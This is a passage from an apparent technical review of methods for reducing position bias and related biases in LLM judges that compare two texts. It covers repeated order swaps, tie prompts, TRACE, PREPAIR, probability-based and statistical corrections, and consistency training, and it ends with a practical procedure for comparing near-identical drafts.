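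On nearly all pairs, a model gave the same verdict all 12 times in at least one of the two orders. The exceptions made up 0.7 to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The proposed explanation is that in one order the position bias and the model's own preference lead to the same choice, which makes the verdict very stable, while in the other order they conflict and the verdict may vary between repeats.

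This suggests a way to stop early. In each round, the program calls the judge once in each order. It stops when one text leads in total votes, or after 12 rounds. Suppose the judge picks A three times when A comes first, and picks B, B and then A when B comes first. The votes are tied after each of the first two rounds and 4–2 for A after the third, so the program stops and A wins.

Early stopping matched the accuracy of the 24-call vote and cut the number of calls by 81% on average. That saving is measured against 24 calls, though. Compared with a single swap, the method is more expensive:

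| Method | Average calls, search results | Average calls, preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One swap | 2 | 2 |
| Early stopping | 3.1 to 4.8 | 3.3 to 9.4 |
| Early stopping with stated confidence | 2.4 to 2.9 | 2.6 to 4.7 |
| Full vote | 24 | 24 |

The third method uses the judge's stated confidence to limit the number of rounds, which slightly reduces accuracy. Both early-stopping methods were clearly more accurate than one swap.

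Vardasbi and colleagues also have good evidence for correcting each pair separately. On one preference dataset, a model was consistent on 37% of pairs, favoured the first slot on 30% and the second on 33%. Its average bias was close to zero, so a single correction for the whole dataset would have done almost nothing.

However, their pairs all had a better text, and stopping as soon as one text leads is risky when neither is better. For the judge with b = 2, if A's advantage is 1, early stopping with up to 12 rounds would name A the winner about 87% of the time, compared with 26% for one swap. If the texts are equally good, each round leaves the votes tied 79% of the time, and any other result ends the procedure with a winner. The chance of a false winner is then 1 − 0.79¹², or about 94%, compared with 21% for one swap. For nearly identical texts, fixing the number of calls in advance and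 requiring a clear margin is safer.

### Ties and stricter instructions

Allowing ties gives the judge a way out of inventing a winner, but the wording of the instructions then decides how large a difference has to be. TraceJudgeBench, the benchmark in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, measures this with five prompts of increasing strictness. All five allow ties:

- The plain prompt asks which answer is better.
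- The warning prompt adds that an answer shouldn't win merely because it looks cited or sourced.
- The third prompt tells the judge to ignore citation formatting, length and polish unless they add something of substance.
- The fourth puts correctness first, and lets more complete support or more specific reasoning break a tie.
- The strictest demands a tie whenever both final answers are equally correct, even if their supporting detail differs.

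The researchers used two sets of 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but only one had citation-like formatting. In the "soft" set, the uncited answer was slightly more specific. In the "moderate" set, the cited answer left out a step. For instance, both answers to one question say that the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico, but only the uncited answer gives the evidence connecting the Black Seminoles with the group that settled there. Two annotators both preferred the uncited answer in 91 of the moderate pairs but only one of the soft pairs.

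With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 50.5% of soft comparisons. The warning alone cut this rate to 0%, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 10%) and DeepSeek V4-Flash (from 24.5%). The cited answers were designed to be worse, but the annotators mostly saw no difference.

The moderate pairs show the downside of making the judges even stricter. The table gives the share of these comparisons in which each judge picked the better answer. Nearly all the others were ties.

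| Judge | Plain | Warning | Ignore display | Correctness first | Strictest | Two-call method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% | 96.5% |

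The collapse under the strictest prompt is mostly due to the judge following instructions, since that prompt tells it to disregard the kind of difference these pairs contain. The fourth column is more worrying because Claude and Gemma often declared ties even though that prompt explicitly allowed better support to break them. On these two sets, the mild warning produced all the useful reduction in inconsistency, with a loss of at most three points. Usami and colleagues' strict prompt had the same side effect on answers of unequal quality.

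Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a judge's verdicts. On a second set of 50 financial questions, Claude chose the better answer 91% of the time with a paraphrase of the fourth prompt. When the prompt also required a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude declared a tie every time.

A tie rate therefore means little unless we know which pairs the judge tied. The researchers classify ties by how people judge the same pair. A tie on two equivalent answers is correct. A tie is "calibrated" if people also find the pair too close to call, as they did on 96% of the soft pairs. A tie is "resolution-destroying" if people agree that one answer is better, because the tie hides a real difference. With the fourth prompt, Claude tied on 42% of the moderate pairs, and only about 12% of those ties were on pairs that people also tied.

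Claude's ties also seem to have depended on order. It returned a tie in 57 of its 200 calls (28.5%). If the 42 pairs are those it tied in at least one order, it tied 15 of them in both orders and 27 in only one.

The two-call method in the last column, TRACE, avoids most of this loss. In the first call, the judge turns both answers into records with fixed fields: the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The records leave out source labels and citation formatting. In the second call, the judge compares the records without seeing the original answers. The judge declared a tie on every pair whose answers differed only in citation formatting, and still picked the better answer in at least 96.5% of moderate comparisons.

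TRACE costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices. Because of the field for missing support, the first call may do much of the judging. A record of facts and reasoning also leaves out style, so the method is much better suited to comparing two technical answers than two versions of a story.

### Telling the judge to avoid position bias

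Telling a judge to avoid position bias takes almost no effort, but it can increase the bias. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, by Padolsey, describes tests at the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation. Across eight models, judges chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. When the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)", the instruction raised the judge's preference for the second option by more than five percentage points. It had different effects with other labels. With the instruction added to one setup that had been more balanced, the judge chose option A only 26.6% of the time.

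Padolsey doesn't give sample sizes for these results, so it is hard to say how reliable the five points are. The judges may have had no bias towards the first option and overcorrected anyway. Whatever the reason, an instruction like this needs testing with the particular judge and labels.

Changing the labels helped a little more. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points, though a preference often remained. They cost nothing to use and combine easily with an order swap.

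### Assessing each text separately

Pointwise scoring rates each text in a separate call, so the order of the two texts can't affect the scores. Two drafts take two calls, the same as comparing them in both orders. Thirty texts take 30 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 870. But the scores are coarse, so close pairs often tie.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that the better method depends on the pairs. They used 319 pairs in which the worse answer looked good but failed to follow the instructions, and 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. They also tested a hybrid, PREPAIR, in which the judge analyses each answer in a separate call, then compares the two using both analyses.

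| Judge | Deceptive pairs: separate scores / direct comparison / PREPAIR | Ordinary pairs: separate scores / direct comparison / PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% / 36.1% / 54.2% | 51.6% / 60.7% / 61.4% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% / 77.7% / 80.9% | 54.6% / 67.9% / 65.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% / 68.0% / 78.1% | 61.7% / 67.2% / 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 85.9% / 86.2% | 52.3% / 69.4% / 69.5% |

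PREPAIR helped most when weak judges compared deceptive pairs. It hardly helped GPT-4o, which did equally well when it analyzed both texts within a single comparison. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR lowered the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about three points.

PREPAIR takes three calls, or four with an order swap, because both orders can use the same analyses. In a ranking, each text's analysis can also be reused in every comparison that includes the text. The swap is still necessary because the final comparison presents one text before the other, and Jeong and colleagues measured accuracy, not how often the verdict changed when the order was swapped.

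Analysing nearly identical texts separately might even introduce a false difference into the comparison. For example, a judge that analyses two copies of a paragraph in separate calls may mention a weak ending in only one of the analyses. Running PREPAIR on exact copies would show whether this happens.

### Using the judge's probabilities

The swap rule ignores how strongly the judge favored one text in each order. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.55 to A, 0.40 to B and 0.05 to a tie when A comes first, and 0.10 to A, 0.85 to B and 0.05 to a tie when B comes first. It picks the first text both times, so the swap rule returns a tie. But adding the probabilities from both orders gives 0.65 for A, 1.25 for B and 0.10 for a tie, so B wins.

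In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) compared this method with the ordinary swap rule on answers to MT-Bench and other difficult questions. Agreement with the reference verdict rose from 75.7% to 81.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o. Contradictions among sets of four answers fell from 20.3% to 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 11.7% to 2.8% for GPT-4o.

Much of this improvement comes from breaking ties. The agreement measure counts a tie as an error whenever the reference has a winner, and most of the contradictions involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. Brocai and Becker's results suggest that this pattern isn't always an error. So the method looks useful for pairs with a real difference in quality, but the results don't show that it helps with equally good texts. Users can set a margin below which the result counts as a tie, and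 Wang, Song and colleagues recommend a small one.

Like the swap, the method takes two calls, but it also needs the judge's probabilities, which many commercial models don't expose. Those probabilities are less informative when the judge reasons first, because reasoning makes them more extreme. If a judge gives the first slot 0.99 in both orders, the two texts' summed probabilities are nearly equal, and a tiny difference decides the winner.

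*TrustJudge* also makes pointwise scores finer. The judge scores on a 100-point scale, and the program averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. With Llama-3.1-70B, this reduced disagreement between scores and direct comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs.

### Estimating the bias from many comparisons

With enough comparisons, a statistical model can estimate a judge's position bias and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues worked out what such a correction can and cannot recover. In their model, the log-odds that text a, shown first, beats text b are:

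θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ

Here θ is a text's quality, x is a feature such as elaborate wording (1 if present, 0 if not), c is the judge's preference for that feature, and κ is its bias towards the first slot. Data from both orders can identify κ, just as they identify b in the two-term model.

The same data cannot separate a text's quality (θ) from what the judge adds for a feature such as elaboration (c). Suppose an elaborate text has quality 1 and the judge adds 1 for elaboration. If its quality were 2 and the judge added nothing, the total would be the same, so making this change for every elaborate text leaves all the predicted verdicts unchanged. The researchers checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts, and even 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c. A "debiased" quality score in this situation therefore depends on an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated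 to the feature.

Correcting for length can make results worse when longer texts are better. When Xu, Zeng and colleagues applied a correction to a set of summaries where this was true, the share of the best summaries they recovered fell from 52% to 43%.

One proposed solution is to write the same content in both a terse and an elaborate version, so that quality stays fixed while the feature changes. The other is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials, but even with 40 labels, only 59% of the useful ones passed. The 40 labels cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons.

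Some judges that ranked perfectly had a large position term, κ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a κ of +1.42, so it picked the first of two equally good texts about 80% of the time. DeepSeek-chat had a κ of −2.40, so it picked the first about 8% of the time. Both found all of the best answers after the correction, and Sonnet also did so without it.

Estimating position bias doesn't require judging every pair in both orders. *DIAL* sets a weaker condition, which three comparisons can satisfy: A shown before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding the three log-odds cancels the strengths of the texts and leaves three times the position term. Real verdicts are noisy, so an estimate needs many such loops, but a large evaluation can still save calls this way. The method assumes that each judge's position bias is constant, which the results of Vardasbi and colleagues contradict.

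Removing the position term also differs from averaging the two orders. With a preference of d = 1 and a position term of b = 2, the judge picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, but without the position term it would be 73%. Averaging keeps the right winner but understates how strongly the judge prefers it. This matters little for a single pair, but it can distort a ranking model fitted to the averages.

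*DIAL* collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges. When only 5% of the comparisons appeared in swapped order, a method that ignored order became much less accurate, while *DIAL* stayed stable. *DIAL* also uses human comparisons to move the judges' shared ranking towards human preferences, since a judge without position bias can still disagree with people.

Zhang and colleagues show in *BayesJudge* that if a judge or a human rater must always pick a winner, no number of verdicts is enough to recover how often the texts were really equal. A 50–50 split could come from strong preferences that happen to balance, or from ties that the rater broke at random. On real summaries, their model's uncertainty was higher where human raters disagreed more (correlation 0.40), so it could help decide which pairs to send to a person.

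All of these methods need many comparisons, so they suit leaderboards better than a choice between two drafts.

### Training judges to agree with themselves

Developers can also train a judge to be consistent. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a pairwise judge with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They trained it on both orders of each pair and gave a consistency reward only when it picked the correct answer in both.

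Requiring correct answers matters because a judge rewarded only for giving the same verdict in both orders could earn that reward by always choosing the longer text. But this requirement limits training to pairs with a known winner. Two equally good drafts have no winner, so a judge trained this way could still favour one slot when comparing near-copies. Training is the main expense, and a single call afterwards costs no more than usual. However, only swapping the order of the texts can confirm that the training worked on a new kind of text.

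### Comparing the strategies side by side

Most remedies come from separate studies with different judges and data, which makes their effects hard to compare. Soumik (2026) tested nine strategies on five judges, in a paper that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with the earlier study of 15 judges. The main measure was agreement with human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench. These were the gains that reached statistical significance before correction for the number of tests:

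| Strategy | Calls | Judge | Gain in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, reasoning and scoring rubric combined | 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5 points |
| Same | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5 points |
| Same | 2 | Llama 3.3-70B | 4.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning alone | 1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3 points |
| Swap alone | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7 points |

The gain for Llama and the gain from the swap alone were not statistically significant after the correction. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by smaller amounts that could be due to chance. With the combined strategy, which uses two calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about $0.015. A cheap judge using this strategy can therefore do at least as well as an expensive one.

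Some of the gain from swapping may come from ties. The human labels include ties, and the swap rule records a tie whenever the two orders produce different verdicts, so it may match more of the human ties without improving the verdicts on other pairs.

Soumik also concludes that position bias is now negligible, at 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. But that figure comes from identical answers with ties allowed, the one case that nearly all judges handle well, so it doesn't contradict the high flip rates on lightly edited stories. The preference for formatted text over plain prose was much larger, between 0.40 and 0.76 for four of the five judges, and swapping the order of the answers doesn't reduce it.

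### Which remedies might affect confirmation bias?

Order swaps, repeated swaps, added probabilities and position terms address only position bias. If a judge initially favors a text because of its position and then argues for it, a swap will often produce a tie, but the reasoning in each call will be just as one-sided. If the judge initially favors a text because of something in it, such as its tone, it may argue for the same text in both orders, and the swap won't correct the bias.

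PREPAIR and TRACE are better candidates. In PREPAIR, the judge analyses each text before seeing the other, so a preference between them can't shape the analysis. TRACE makes the judge record evidence before it names a winner. Neither study measured an early preference or checked whether the judge weighed evidence more fairly, so their gains in accuracy could have other causes.

One-sided reasoning doesn't always seem to be the problem. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations in which a judge had picked the wrong answer, and 64 of them correctly described that answer's faults. A remedy that only made judges search for more evidence wouldn't have fixed those errors, because the explanations already included evidence against the chosen answer.

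Deference to hints can be avoided more simply, by writing a prompt that doesn't reveal which draft is newer, who wrote each one or which one the user prefers.

### A procedure for two nearly identical drafts

Someone using an LLM judge to choose between two close drafts can combine the cheaper remedies. The numbers of calls below are suggestions, and the first two steps are needed only once for each judge and prompt.

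1. **Test the judge on exact copies.** Name one criterion, use neutral labels and allow ties. Then give the judge about 30 texts of the same kind, each paired with itself. If it names more than one or two winners, change the prompt or the judge. A perfect result still leaves room for a false-winner rate of up to about 10%.

2. **Check that it can still detect real gaps.** Take another 30 texts and damage a copy of each by removing a step, changing a date or deleting a "not". For a question of style, weaken a sentence instead. Show each pair in both orders. If the judge often ties, the prompt is too strict. If it flips, it can't see differences of that size, and its verdict on the real drafts will mean little.

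3. **Judge the real drafts in both orders.** Make five separate calls in each order, and don't stop when one draft takes the lead. If one draft wins at least nine of the ten calls, prefer it. A judge choosing at random would produce such a result about 2% of the time. This assumes that the calls vary independently. If the judge simply repeats itself within each order, the ten calls are worth little more than two.

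4. **Treat anything less as "no clear difference".** If the first slot wins nearly every call, position is deciding. If the wins are scattered, the judge is mostly guessing. In a revision loop, stop there. If the choice matters, ask a person, or ask the judge a narrower question that it can check, such as whether both drafts give the same date.

5. **Report flips and ties together.** For a single pair, give the number of wins and ties in each order. For a set of pairs, give the shares with the same winner twice, the first slot twice, the second slot twice, a tie in one order and a tie in both. Add the share of damaged texts that the judge caught.
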